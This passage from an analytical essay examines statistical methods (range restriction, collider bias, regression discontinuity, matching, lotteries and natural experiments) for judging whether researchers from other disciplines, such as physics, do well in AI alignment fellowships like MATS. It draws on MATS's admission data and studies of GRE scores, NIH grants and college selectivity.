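For a funder, that comparison is useful even without an estimate of the discipline effect. A marginal outsider at 2.0 is better than a marginal insider at 1.5, so the funder could improve its cohort by giving some of the insiders' places to outsiders. It should do so even though, in this model, their discipline contributes nothing. (It would get better ordinary work this way, but no more notable contributions, since everyone above 3 is already in.)

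Marginal comparisons can still mislead if the decision-maker has other aims. *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2022) treats the decision as a version of the Roy model in which a judge or lender, rather than a worker, chooses between two options. It shows that if the decision-maker also weighs factors the researcher can't observe, a researcher who knows the marginal results perfectly may find bias where there is none or miss bias that exists. This can happen even if those factors are unrelated to group membership.

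Suppose a fellowship requires an ability of 1.5 from applicants who will work in its office and 2.0 from those who want to work remotely, whatever their discipline. Half of the outsiders and half of the insiders want to work remotely, but the researcher doesn't know which ones. If outsiders' ability has the wider spread, 36% of the marginal outsiders will be remote applicants, compared with 29% of the marginal insiders, because relatively more outsiders are close to the higher bar. Marginal outsiders would then average 1.68 and marginal insiders 1.65. The error is tiny here, but it would grow if the two requirements were further apart.

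To estimate the discipline effect itself, a researcher would have to take the difference in performance between the two groups' marginal entrants and subtract the difference in their ability. A program's records can show what score it required of each group, but converting those scores into ability is harder, because a gap of 0.5 between the two bars means a difference of 0.5 in ability only if the screen is perfect. If scores correlate 0.5 with ability, the difference in ability is 0.25, and if they are uncorrelated, it is zero.

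## Check whether the screen's measures predict later work

If a program has kept its admission scores, an analyst can compare physicists with ML graduates who had the same score and attribute any remaining difference in their work to discipline. This would work in the model with unequal bars, because the program there admits people on the score alone, and applicants from both groups with the same score are equally able on average, even if the score is noisy.

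The adjustment fails if the physicists who apply differ in ability from the ML graduates who apply. Suppose the average physicist applicant is 0.4 standard deviations higher in ability and the score has a correlation of 0.5 with ability. Among people with the same score, the physicists would still be 0.3 standard deviations higher, because adjusting for the score removes only a quarter of the gap. The adjustment also fails if the program used information that the score leaves out, or if the score rewards skills that matter little in the work. The analyst therefore needs to know how well the scores predict later work. The unsigned site of MATS analyses has some evidence on this.

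### A coding test that predicted admission

In the three cohorts before summer 2026, applicants to MATS took a coding test from the company CodeSignal. MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares their scores with admission decisions and with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. It measures how well the scores predict admission by the *AUC* (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen applicant who got in had a higher score than a randomly chosen one who didn't. The AUC is 0.5 for a useless test and 1 for a perfect one.

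| Cohort | Applicants with scores | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with scores and ratings | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted fairly well who got into MATS, but it predicted almost nothing about how mentors would rate them. The site recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

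With so few fellows, each correlation with ratings is uncertain by about 0.25 in either direction. Pooling the three cohorts gives a correlation of about −0.09, with a plausible range from −0.23 to +0.05. Some of the AUC may come from cheating, because the analysis scores applicants caught cheating as zero, and MATS presumably rejected them for it. Reviewers probably also looked at the coding scores when choosing fellows, so the AUC partly measures how much reviewers relied on those scores.

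Applications as a whole predicted ratings better. The shares of variance cited earlier (8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts) come from MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*. Two of them exceed the "at most ~25%" stated in the MATS site's overview.

The overview may still be closer to the truth. The regressions for the two later cohorts seem to use nine features to explain the ratings of 67 and 55 fellows, and nine columns of random numbers would explain about 14% and 17% of the variance on average. The standard adjustment for this lowers the share of variance explained from 34% to about 23% in the first of these cohorts and from 26% to about 12% in the second.

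Automated scores may be a particularly poor basis for adjustment. In MATS's analysis of the two later cohorts, human reviewers' scores explained 16% and 18% of the variance in ratings, while a language model's counts of familiar, applied and expert skills explained 5% and 6%, barely more than random numbers would. The analysis left out the rest of the language model's rubric, so the full composite score might do better.

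### Measures of later work that disagree

The site has results from a second test for summer 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly ran a stream that used a five-hour take-home exercise in research engineering. MATS's *A8 — Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of +0.05 between the composite score and the results of the 87 people who completed the exercise, with an uncertainty range of −0.17 to +0.26. This is weak evidence against the composite score, partly because these people had already passed several screens. A five-hour engineering exercise also tests only one part of alignment research.

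Mentors' ratings cover more, but they may not distinguish well between strengths. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* reports that a single factor explains 60% to 69% of the variation in these four ratings, depending on the cohort. The site attributes this to a *halo effect*, in which a mentor's general opinion of someone affects every rating. Good researchers may also just be good at all four things. But if a physicist executes research very well and knows little about AI safety, her mentor's ratings might understate the difference.

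Other measures of success correlate only weakly with mentors' ratings. In MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, reviewers' scores for fellows' research plans had correlations of +0.23, +0.11 and +0.06 with those ratings, and almost no correlation with whether fellows later published.

Publications seem easier to predict. MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* gives AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78, though it tested each model on the same small group used to fit it. The strongest predictor in the two latest cohorts was the reviewers' score for earlier publications, so adjusting for features chosen this way might mostly mean adjusting for the habit of publishing. Publications also take time to become a useful measure, as only 12 of the 87 fellows in the latest cohort had published.

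### Range restriction

A test can predict performance well among applicants but poorly among fellows because the fellows' scores are too similar. Statisticians call this *range restriction*. Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.5 with performance, and a program admits the top 5% of applicants on that test alone. The standard deviation of the fellows' scores is 37% of the applicants', and the correlation falls to 0.21. In a cohort of 57 fellows, a correlation of 0.21 would usually be too small to distinguish from zero.

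The composite score also predicts less well among people who have passed a screen. MATS reports that the score's AUC for predicting whether a stream ranked someone was 0.82 among all empirical applicants, but 0.68 among those who reached the third stage. The higher figure exaggerates the score's accuracy because streams had no chance to rank most of the people the score had already removed.

Psychologists often correct for range restriction with a formula associated with Robert Thorndike:

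- corrected correlation = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

Here *r* is the correlation among entrants, and *u* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of entrants' scores. In the example, *r* is 0.21 and *u* is 2.69, and the formula returns the original 0.5. It assumes that the program selected on this measure and that performance rises linearly with the score, with the same scatter at every score.

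The formula can't turn a negative correlation into a positive one, because *u* and the square root are both positive. When selection has narrowed the range, *u* is greater than 1, so the correction moves any nonzero correlation further from zero. If applicants' CodeSignal scores were 1.5 times as spread out as fellows' scores, the correlation of −0.18 would become −0.27. An analyst who suspects that the test does predict good work needs another explanation for the negative sign, such as chance or the program's use of several measures at once.

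### Collider bias

Suppose coding and research judgment are independent among applicants, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Performance is 0.3 × coding + 0.7 × judgment. A program adds the two skills and admits the top 5%. The correlation between coding and performance is +0.39 among applicants and −0.45 among those admitted.

The sign changes because applicants can make up for a lower score on one skill with a higher score on the other. Admission in this example requires a total of at least 2.33. An applicant with average coding needs a judgment score of at least 2.33, so her performance will be at least 1.63. An excellent coder with a score of 2 needs only 0.33 for judgment, so his performance could be as low as 0.83. Among the people admitted, better coders therefore tend to have worse judgment (the correlation is −0.76), and judgment matters more than coding for performance.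 This is called *collider bias* because, in a causal diagram, the arrows from coding and judgment would collide at admission.

Thorndike's formula makes the error worse here, changing −0.45 to −0.56. A longer version, for selection on a third measure, recovers the correct +0.39, but it requires the total score the program used to select people. The older MATS cohorts have no such score because each stream reviewed its own applicants.

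The correlation among entrants depends heavily on what the program rewards. In the next table, coding and judgment affect performance as before, and the program always admits 5%. An average applicant's performance is 0. Luck means anything that affects admission but not performance, such as knowing the right person.

| What the program selects on | Coding's correlation with performance among entrants | Entrants' average performance |
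|---|---|---|
| Coding alone | +0.16 | 0.62 |
| Coding and judgment equally | −0.45 | 1.46 |
| Coding and judgment, weighted 0.3 and 0.7 | +0.16 | 1.57 |
| Judgment alone | +0.76 | 1.44 |
| Coding, judgment and luck equally | +0.03 | 1.19 |

A program in the second row would do better to keep its coding test but give it less weight. If it dropped the test because of the −0.45 correlation, its entrants would be slightly worse, at 1.44 instead of 1.46.

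The last row is close to what MATS found. A coding test with a useful correlation of +0.39 among applicants could easily have a correlation of about zero among fellows, so the CodeSignal results are a better argument for giving the test less weight than for dropping it.

The separate ratings also show a hint of collider bias. CodeSignal scores correlated negatively with mentors' ratings of fellows' commitment to the mission (−0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). Learning to code probably doesn't make people less committed, but weak coders may have needed unusual commitment to get in. The samples are small, so chance could also explain much of the pattern.

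### Outsiders among those admitted

The same bias can make a distant background look like an advantage. Suppose half of the applicants are outsiders who, on average, match insiders in judgment but are one standard deviation worse at coding. The program adds each applicant's coding and judgment scores and admits the top 5% overall.

| Comparison | Outsiders' average performance compared with insiders' |
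|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.30 worse |
| Everyone who got in | 0.13 better |
| Entrants with the same admission score | 0.20 better |

The outsiders who got in mostly did so because they had excellent judgment, which the program undervalued. Adjusting for the admission score makes the mistake larger, because an outsider with the same total score as an insider tends to have better judgment and weaker coding skills. If the analyst had separate scores for coding and judgment, adjusting for both would correctly remove the difference, since weaker coding is the outsiders' only disadvantage in this example. But this would require accurate scores for every trait that affected both admission and performance.

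Adjusting for MATS's composite score has another problem, because the score already discounts research from distant fields. Physicists would again have more research skill than ML graduates with the same score, so an analyst would need the research score from before the discount.

ML fluency can look useless among fellows for the same reason that coding did. A physicist who couldn't train a model when she applied may have got in because she was outstanding in some other way. Even if she then does as well as her ML-fluent colleagues, ML fluency may still matter for the average physicist who applies.

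Applicants with higher mathematics scores were less likely to finish in the top half on the take-home exercise, with an AUC of 0.34. A similar trade-off might explain this odd result, because the stream chose whom to test and may have invited some weaker engineers for their strong mathematics.

Mentors in one cohort seem to have rated fellows from other fields more highly. MATS's *D3 — Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* groups 86 fellows by who wrote their references. The nine with an academic referee from a science or engineering field outside AI had an average rating of 7.90, compared with 7.38 for everyone else. The 40 with an academic referee from AI or ML averaged 7.18, compared with 7.67 for the rest.

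A referee's field is only a rough guide to the fellow's field, and one or two exceptional people could have raised the average of a group of nine. Collider bias is also a plausible explanation, because someone without an ML professor to vouch for her may have needed a stronger application in other respects. The analysis covers only people who got in, so it can't show whether applicants with such referees would generally do better.

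### The dispute over GRE scores

Physicists have argued over the same problem in their own admissions. Many American physics departments have used the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which includes general quantitative and verbal tests and a separate physics test. Miller, Zwickl and colleagues (2019), in *Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria limit access to underrepresented groups*, studied 3,962 students who entered 24 doctoral programs between 2000 and 2010. They used a regression to estimate how GRE scores and undergraduate grades were related to finishing the doctorate, adjusting for gender, race, citizenship and program ranking.

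Undergraduate grades predicted doctoral completion in all four of Miller and colleagues' models, and quantitative test scores did in two. Physics and verbal test scores weren't statistically significant predictors in any. In the model for US students, those at the 90th percentile on the physics test had a completion probability only 7% higher than those at the 10th. The researchers concluded that below-average scores don't imply a below-average chance of getting a doctorate.

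Weissman (2020), in *Do GRE scores help predict getting a physics Ph.D.?*, objected that the analysis suffered from range restriction and "collider-like stratification bias", among other errors. The second objection is to the adjustment for program ranking, which used three tiers. A student with a low GRE score at a top program probably had another strength that the data didn't include, such as excellent research experience. If that strength also helped her finish, comparing her with high scorers in the same tier would make the GRE look less useful than it is among applicants. Weissman's 2019 preprint of the comment also criticised how the study handled results that weren't statistically significant, since failing to detect a relationship doesn't prove there is none.

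In *Response to comment on “Typical physics Ph.D. admissions criteria”* (2020), Miller and colleagues reported a new model that left out the tiers. The estimated effect of the physics test hardly changed, and they took this as evidence that collider bias was minimal. But the model measured each student's score relative to the average for her program and let completion rates vary by program. It therefore still compared students admitted to the same program, an even narrower group than a tier, so it can't rule out the bias that Weissman described.

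Its estimate was also less clearly negligible than the reply implied. Scoring 40 percentile points higher on the physics test would raise the odds of finishing by about 26% (*p* = 0.06, just above the usual threshold for statistical significance).

Miller and colleagues had a better answer on range restriction, at least for the physics test. The middle half of their students spanned 43 percentile points on it, compared with 49 for everyone who took the GRE intending to study physics. Thorndike's correction would therefore make little difference for that test, although scores within a single program may be more restricted. On the quantitative test, the middle half of their students spanned 10 points, compared with 22. That is less than half, though the reply describes it as about two-thirds. The correction could roughly double a small correlation on that test.

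The choice of outcome matters here, as it did at MATS. Small (2020), in *The usefulness of GRE scores*, pointed out that completion, a yes-or-no measure, hides differences between students who finish. He cited a large meta-analysis that found GRE scores predicted finer measures, such as research productivity and faculty ratings.

The American Association of Physics Teachers' *Statement on Use of GRE for Admission to Graduate Physics Programs* nonetheless cites the 2019 study and strongly recommends that departments stop using the GRE in admissions. Departments could reasonably stop for another reason, even if the test predicts success. Women made up 20% of US physics test takers but only 11% of those who scored above 700, roughly the minimum that about a quarter of programs publicised. But the 2019 study can't establish how well the test would predict success among all applicants, because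 it has no outcomes for those whom departments rejected.

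## Compare people close to the admission line

The GRE studies followed only admitted students. If a program also follows the people it rejects, an analyst can compare those who just got in with those who just missed. If the admission line is 2.40, someone who scores 2.41 probably isn't much more capable than someone who scores 2.39. If the people just above the line later do much better work than those just below it, admission is probably the reason.

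Economists call this method *regression discontinuity*. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2023) defines it by a score, a cutoff, and a rule that gives the treatment to everyone above the cutoff and nobody below it. The analyst fits one curve to the later results of people below the line and another to the results of people above it, then measures the gap between the curves at the line. That gap is the effect of admission, provided that nothing else changes abruptly at the same score and that applicants can't manipulate their scores to get just over the line. The idea goes back to a 1960 paper by Thistlethwaite and Campbell. According to *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021), they thought of the rule as a sort of random assignment for people near the cutoff.

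### What the gap measures

Comparing physicists who narrowly got into a fellowship with those who narrowly missed measures what the fellowship did for the physicists who got in. It can't show what physics training adds, because everyone in the comparison is a physicist.

The next table gives invented figures for physicists and ML graduates. Outside reviewers have rated everyone's later work out of 10, including that of people the fellowship rejected.

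| | Just missed | Just got in | Effect of the fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 4.0 | 5.5 | +1.5 |
| ML graduates | 4.5 | 5.0 | +0.5 |
| Physicists' lead | −0.5 | +0.5 | |

The right-hand column shows that physicists gain three times as much from the fellowship as ML graduates do. The bottom row, which compares the two groups at the admission line, is the starting point for estimating the discipline effect. Physicists do slightly worse than ML graduates without the fellowship and slightly better than them with it, which could happen if the fellowship taught ML to people who lacked it. Neither figure in that row can be read as the discipline effect yet, because physicists and ML graduates at the line may not be equally able.

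Most results that fellowships publish concern the right-hand column. In 2024, for example, MATS surveyed 72 alumni of its first four programs, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the program. Because the survey included no rejected applicants, it relies on the alumni's own guesses.

### Equal composite scores and unequal skill

Comparing people at the line avoids the problem with averages, which include people far above it. At MATS, however, two people with the same composite score can differ a lot in research skill because of the relevance multiplier. Suppose the line is 2.40, and everyone near it scores 2.5 for technical execution and 3 for soft skills. With the multipliers in MATS's *Are the composite weights right?*, an ML graduate with direct experience reaches the line with a research score of 2.15, while a physicist whose research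 was distant needs 3.58.

The analyst can therefore match this physicist with either of two ML graduates. The figures for later work are invented and use the same 0–4 scale.

| | Research score before the discount | Composite score | Later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicist at the line | 3.58 | 2.40 | 3.0 |
| ML graduate with the same composite score | 2.15 | 2.40 | 2.4 |
| ML graduate with the same underlying scores | 3.58 | 3.12 | 3.2 |

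Matching on the composite score tests whether the program's discount is correct. The physicist does better by 0.6, so the discount is too large. MATS would gain by admitting some physicists just below the line instead of ML graduates just above it.

Matching people on their underlying scores comes closer to isolating the effect of discipline. The physicist now does worse by 0.2, so an ML background would have been slightly more useful for someone with her research skill. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only the first might credit physics with an advantage that came from the admission bar.

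Matching on underlying scores has two drawbacks. It compares a physicist at the line with an ML graduate far above it, so the two are no longer both marginal entrants. It also leaves out many admitted ML graduates. With the other scores held at these values, MATS would admit ML graduates with research scores between 2.15 and 3.58 but not distant physicists with the same scores.

A more basic difficulty is that the physicist may have learned to do research during her doctorate. If so, holding her research score fixed removes part of the effect of her physics training. To hold only general ability fixed, an analyst would ideally use a measure from before the doctorate, such as school exam results, but fellowships are unlikely to have kept comparable ones.

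MATS could at least match people on their underlying scores, because anyone with access to its records could divide the discount out of the research score.

### Near misses for medical research grants

*Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019), the best-known example of this method in science funding, seems at first to show that rejection is good for people. It covers junior scientists who applied for R01 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. These grants average $1.3 million over five years. Among applicants within five points of the funding line, 623 missed out and 561 won grants.

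Before the decision, the two groups did not differ significantly on any of 11 characteristics, including earlier publications, citations and the reputation of their institutions. Wang and colleagues also found no significant bunching of applicants on one side of the line, which would have suggested that someone had manipulated the scores.

The NIH funded some applicants below the line and turned down some above it. Economists call such a design *fuzzy*, and they handle it by comparing people above the line with people below it, whether or not they got the money. If the NIH funded 80% of those above and 20% of those below, the funding rates would differ by 60 percentage points. A 3-point gap in later results would then mean that funding had an effect of 3/0.6, or 5 points. This assumes that being above the line affects people's later work only through funding.

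Over the next five years, 16.1% of the near misses' papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners, even though the near misses had about $0.29 million less NIH funding per person. In the fuzzy estimate, a near miss raised the chance of such a paper by 6.1% over ten years (*p* = 0.041, only just statistically significant).

But these figures cover only people who stayed active in the NIH system, and Wang and colleagues estimated that a near miss added 12.6% to the chance of leaving it permanently. If the weaker scientists left, those who stayed would look better even if they had learned nothing from rejection.

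To test this, the researchers removed narrow winners until both groups had lost the same share of people. They chose those with many papers but few highly cited ones, which raised the remaining winners' success rate as much as they reasonably could. The near misses still had the higher rate. The researchers concluded that departures explain only part of the lead, and that failure may teach useful lessons or strengthen people's resolve.

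This test is demanding, but it applies only to the share of papers that are highly cited. After the removal, the near misses' lead in the number of highly cited papers per person was no longer statistically significant. The lead also shrinks if people who left are counted as producing nothing. About 11% fewer near misses than narrow winners remained active, and those who remained published about as many papers each as the narrow winners did. The near misses' lead of 21% would then fall to about 7% at most per original applicant.

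Departures could bias a comparison of disciplines more, because a rejected physicist can return to physics. Suppose that physicists and ML graduates near the line are equally able, and that 40% of the physicists who just miss admission give up on alignment but only 10% of the ML graduates do. If the least able always leave, the remaining physicists will on average be 0.45 standard deviations more able than the remaining ML graduates. The analyst needs to follow everyone who was near the line, including those who left alignment.

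### Matching people by who accepted them

Fellowships learn things from interviews and references that outside analysts won't see. Dale and Krueger (2002), in *Estimating the Payoff to Attending a More Selective College*, found a way to use such information without seeing it. They asked whether selective American colleges raise their students' earnings or just admit people who would have earned more anyway. They compared students who had matching sets of acceptances and rejections from equally selective colleges, reasoning that admissions officers must have thought these students about equally good.

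In one of their invented examples, a college with an average score of 1280 on the SAT, a standard admissions test, rejects two students. Colleges with averages of 1226 and 1215 accept them both, and each student picks a different one. Any difference in their later earnings is then more likely to come from the college.

The real data covered 14,238 full-time workers who had entered 30 colleges in 1976. When Dale and Krueger adjusted only for things like test scores and family background, students who went to a college with an average SAT score 100 points higher earned about 7.6% more in 1995. They could match 6,335 of the workers with at least one other worker. For this group, the same adjustment gave about 8%, but comparing people within each matched set gave about −2%, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

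Dale and Krueger (2011) returned to the question in *Estimating the Return to College Selectivity over the Career*, using official earnings records and a related adjustment for the colleges that students had applied to. The earnings payoff from attending a more selective college was again generally close to zero, but it remained large for black and Hispanic students and for students whose parents had less education. A program can therefore help people who arrive with fewer advantages a lot, even if it does little for its average entrant. Those people might include outsiders with no contacts in alignment.

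An analyst could use almost the same method to compare fellowships, by finding physicists with offers from both MATS and PIBBSS and comparing those who chose one with those who chose the other. The main assumption is that the choice is unrelated to unmeasured ability. Dale and Krueger could not be sure of that, because 62% of the students with more than one offer took the most selective college, and those who didn't may have been unusual. Similarly, a physicist may turn down MATS because her ideas are too conceptual for an empirical project.

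Comparing disciplines would mean matching physicists with ML graduates who were accepted and rejected by the same fellowships. Dale and Krueger's model assumes that each college holds all its applicants to one threshold. But MATS discounts a physicist's research if it is far from alignment, so a MATS offer suggests greater research skill in a physicist than in an ML graduate. If PIBBSS favours outsiders, its offers might suggest less skill in a physicist than in an ML graduate. Matching on these offers would therefore pair people who had met different standards. It would be safer to match on tests that reviewers mark without knowing the applicant's field.

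This comparison also has practical limits. Dale and Krueger could match only 44% of their sample, even after treating colleges within 25 SAT points of each other as equivalent, and fellowships have no common scale like the SAT. But the information is easy to collect. They relied on a survey that asked people, about twenty years later, which other colleges they had seriously considered and whether they got in. Fellowships could ask all their applicants, including those they rejected, a similar question.

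### Exceptions at MATS

MATS advanced 14 people to its mentors without the usual composite score because their coding-test scores were in the top 10%. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that mentors ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the ordinary way. It concludes that the exception added "clear value".

A clean test would need both groups to be close to the admission line. The coding group's average composite score was 2.55, above the 2.46 average for all empirical applicants who reached mentors, which is odd for people who supposedly needed an exception. The 14 lowest regular entrants averaged 0.06, below the 1.78 average for rejected applicants. It is unclear how anyone with a score near zero advanced in the ordinary way, unless they came through another track or their scores were wrong. So the test compares fairly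 typical applicants who had excellent coding scores with a handful of people who probably shouldn't be included.

The numbers are also very small. Mentors ranked about 19% of all the empirical applicants who reached them. At that rate, they would rank nobody in a group of 14 about one time in twenty.

The other exception involves people who had trained with Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind and selects his own MATS fellows. MATS identified 23 of his trainees among its applicants. Eight of the 14 who had failed the second stage (57%) were ranked by at least one stream, as were five of the nine who had passed (56%). Among his trainees, the composite score apparently did not predict whom mentors would want.

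This might mean that the composite score misses good people, but Nanda's trainees differ from other low scorers in several ways. According to his call for an earlier round, *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me* (2025), applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem of their choice, and the best 32 or so get five weeks of paid online training. Doing well on that task may be better evidence of research ability than anything on a CV. The trainees then had time to improve, since the training for summer 2026 was due to run from 2 February to 6 March, according to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025).

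They also had better access to mentors. Some may have been on Nanda's own list. In an earlier cohort, five people who had done only the training found other mentors as a result. Ability, training and contacts could each explain the 57%.

MATS doesn't report how many people in either group were outsiders. Nanda welcomes all backgrounds, but the 33 people he lists from his four most recent cohorts at the time of that call include only one physics doctoral student and one neuroscience postdoc.

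A third group is larger but has attracted less attention. MATS also advanced 118 people because its language model had recommended them to mentors other than Nanda. Their average composite score was 2.25, and mentors ranked 11% of them. If MATS divided this group by home discipline, it could compare outsiders and insiders whose scores were only moderately below average, though the comparison would still measure only what mentors wanted.

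### A blurred cutoff

To apply regression discontinuity to MATS, an analyst would first have to find the admission cutoff. The analysis of the exceptions gives it as 0.00, which must be wrong, because the same analysis describes an average of 2.12 as clearly below the cutoff.

The line also did not divide people cleanly. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* splits the empirical applicants into fifths by composite score. From the lowest fifth to the highest, the share who reached mentors was 16%, 30%, 31%, 58% and 99.7%. With a sharp cutoff, at least four of these figures would be 0% or 100%. A fuzzy design could still work if the chance of advancing jumped at a particular score, but fifths are too wide to show whether it did.

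The results are stranger among people who reached mentors. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* divides 575 of them into tenths by score.

| Tenth, by composite score | Applicants | Share ranked by mentors |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 58 | 19.0% |
| Second | 59 | 6.8% |
| Third | 56 | 30.4% |
| Fourth | 62 | 1.6% |
| Fifth | 53 | 28.3% |
| Sixth | 61 | 16.4% |
| Seventh | 53 | 26.4% |
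| Eighth | 58 | 27.6% |
| Ninth | 57 | 35.1% |
| Highest | 58 | 37.9% |

The table shows that mentors ranked about 130 of the 575 people, and 32 of those were in the lowest three tenths. A hard floor at the 30th percentile would therefore have removed about a quarter of the people mentors wanted. This contradicts the commentary, which claims that people in the bottom several tenths "essentially never get ranked" and recommends a floor at around the 30th to 40th percentile, saying it would not exclude anyone with a real chance. Only the second and fourth tenths look anything like the commentary's description.

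Chance alone is very unlikely to explain why mentors ranked 17 people in the third tenth, one in the fourth and 15 in the fifth. The exceptions may be part of the reason, because Nanda's trainees and others who advanced without the usual score would tend to be in the lower tenths, and mentors wanted many of them. A data error is also possible.

Exceptions like these would complicate a comparison of disciplines. If the physicists near the line had reached mentors through their composite scores, while many of the ML graduates had reached them through a coding test or a mentor's training, the two groups would differ in more than discipline. The analyst could classify everyone by score, as in the NIH study, but would need to know who had advanced by exception and why.

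Clearing the second-stage line also only gets applicants as far as the mentors. Even in the top fifth of all empirical applicants, mentors ranked only 29%, so most people who barely cleared the line never became fellows. The 63 people on the waiting list might be a better comparison group, since mentors in at least one stream had wanted each of them. The last person to get an offer from a stream is probably much like the first on its waiting list, though each stream has only a few people on either side of its line.

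### Lotteries among near-equals

A fellowship could avoid these problems by drawing lots among applicants it can't tell apart. The British Academy does this for its Small Research Grants. Its Fellows check whether applications are good enough, and a draw decides which of the 60% or so that pass get the money. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes the Austrian Science Fund's 1000 Ideas program, in which an international jury picks out the anonymised proposals that deserve funding and a draw settles the final decisions. Nature's *When the best decision is no decision* (2026) reports that a new wave of funders is using lotteries to break ties between top proposals.

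A lottery for fellowship places would not measure the discipline effect by itself, because it can't randomly assign who has a physics doctorate. It would give an unbiased estimate of the fellowship's effect on physicists and on ML graduates. It would also make the physicists who won places representative of all the physicists in the draw, rather than favoring those with a well-placed referee. If the fellowship kept everyone's underlying scores, an analyst could then match physicists with ML graduates on those scores without having to account for why each was admitted.

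Fellowships worried about losing good people should be able to keep the loss small by limiting the draw to a narrow range of scores. Suppose a fellowship with 2,200 applicants and 120 places admits the top 80 by score, then draws 40 of the next 80 at random. If scores correlate at 0.5 with ability, those 40 will be on average about 0.04 standard deviations less able than the 40 with the next-highest scores. In return, the fellowship gets 40 rejected applicants who are directly comparable with 40 of its fellows.

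Mentors have a stronger objection, because they will work with the person for months and want someone who suits the project. A program could respect that by drawing lots only among applicants whom a mentor has already agreed to supervise. Some mentors may also be confident that they can pick the best of a close group, but Nanda calls his assessments "super noisy" even though he has a research write-up from each applicant.

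Applicants may dislike having luck decide after spending many hours on an application, even though luck already plays a large part. Critics have called research funders' partial lotteries unfair, too blunt and a threat to quality. But the British Academy's chief executive said that under its lottery, rejected applicants had become more accepting of the result and many more scholars from ethnic minorities were applying and winning, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

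The British Academy also received about 70% more applications after it introduced the draw. If a fellowship saw a similar increase, different people would be applying, and it couldn't safely pool cohorts from before and after the change. Its applicants would also have more at stake than the Academy's. A historian who misses out on £10,000 usually still has a university post, but a physicist who loses a draw for a fellowship may have to wait another year to work on alignment.

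## Use outside events and open contests that bypass the screens

A lottery requires a fellowship willing to run one. Outside events need no one's consent, and they can partly substitute for a lottery when they push researchers out of one subject or open another to newcomers. Open contests let people take part without going through a selection committee. These are examples of a *natural comparison*, in which rules, chance or outside events, rather than ability, decide who enters.

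Like a lottery, outside events and open contests can't isolate the effect of discipline by themselves, because they don't determine who trained in physics. But if a university closed its physics department and moved all the staff into alignment, the results could show how people do in a field far from their own, including those who would have preferred to stay in physics.

### Researchers pushed out of their subjects

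Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured how far researchers' papers and patents departed from their own earlier work. The further people moved, the less impact the new work had. They call this the pivot penalty. It could partly be selection, since people may be more inclined to change subject when their old work is going badly. They therefore also studied unexpected events, including the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave people in many fields the same reason to change subject at the same time, and they still found the penalty. Some selection remains, because most people could choose whether to work on Covid, and a physicist who did so may have had less to lose than one who stayed in physics.

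Competition gave some American mathematicians a less welcome reason to move after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, roughly a tenth of the total, and about a third of them settled in the United States. Because Soviet mathematics had developed in relative isolation and was strong in particular areas, some Americans suddenly faced many new competitors while others were hardly affected.

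In *Cognitive Mobility*, Borjas and Doran (2015) tracked American mathematicians using a database of their publications from 1940 to 2009, sorted into 73 fields. They measured each field's exposure to the Soviet influx by what Soviet mathematicians had worked on before 1992. The émigrés' own fields would have been a less reliable measure, because American demand partly determined which mathematicians came.

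Americans moved out of the fields where the Soviets were strong, and new American mathematicians avoided those fields for the next two decades. People who changed fields took longer to produce their next paper than people who stayed where they had experience. The time to the next paper also grew for the Americans who faced the most competition, perhaps because many of them were trying to enter the same areas at once.

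The arrival of Soviet mathematicians affected everyone in an exposed field, but not everyone changed fields. In Borjas and Doran's model, which resembles the Roy model, a mathematician leaves only if the newcomers reduce her productivity more than moving would. Experienced and high-ability mathematicians were less likely to switch. Borjas and Doran think the most able probably gained the most from having Soviet colleagues nearby. The people who moved were therefore weaker than average, and some of their delay may reflect that rather than the change of field. Judging by these movers would make outsiders look worse than they are.

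An analyst might try to avoid this problem by comparing everyone in the exposed fields with everyone in the others, whether or not they moved. This isolates the effect of moving only if the outside event affects people's work in no other way. The Soviet arrivals also competed with the people who stayed, and in earlier work Borjas and Doran had found that competing Americans published significantly less. Suppose that output falls by 10% more in the exposed fields, and that an extra 20% of the people there change field. If changing field caused the whole fall, each move would reduce the mover's output by half. If competition alone accounted for 8 of the 10 points, each move would reduce it by only a tenth.

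All these moves were within mathematics. Someone who changes branches keeps the same standards of proof and usually the same department, while a physicist who enters alignment may lose both.

### When a leading scientist dies

Other events make a field easier to enter. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied what happened to parts of the life sciences after 452 eminent researchers died while still active. About 41% of the deaths were sudden, and the main results held for both these and deaths after a long illness.

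The researchers defined each subfield as the set of articles that an algorithm matched by text to one of the dead scientist's recent papers. These subfields were narrow. One, built around a paper by the biologist Ira Herskowitz on how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related articles. The researchers compared 3,076 subfields whose star had died with 31,142 similar ones whose star was still alive.

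Relative to the comparison subfields, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 20.7%, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The rise was mostly in papers that were later cited often.
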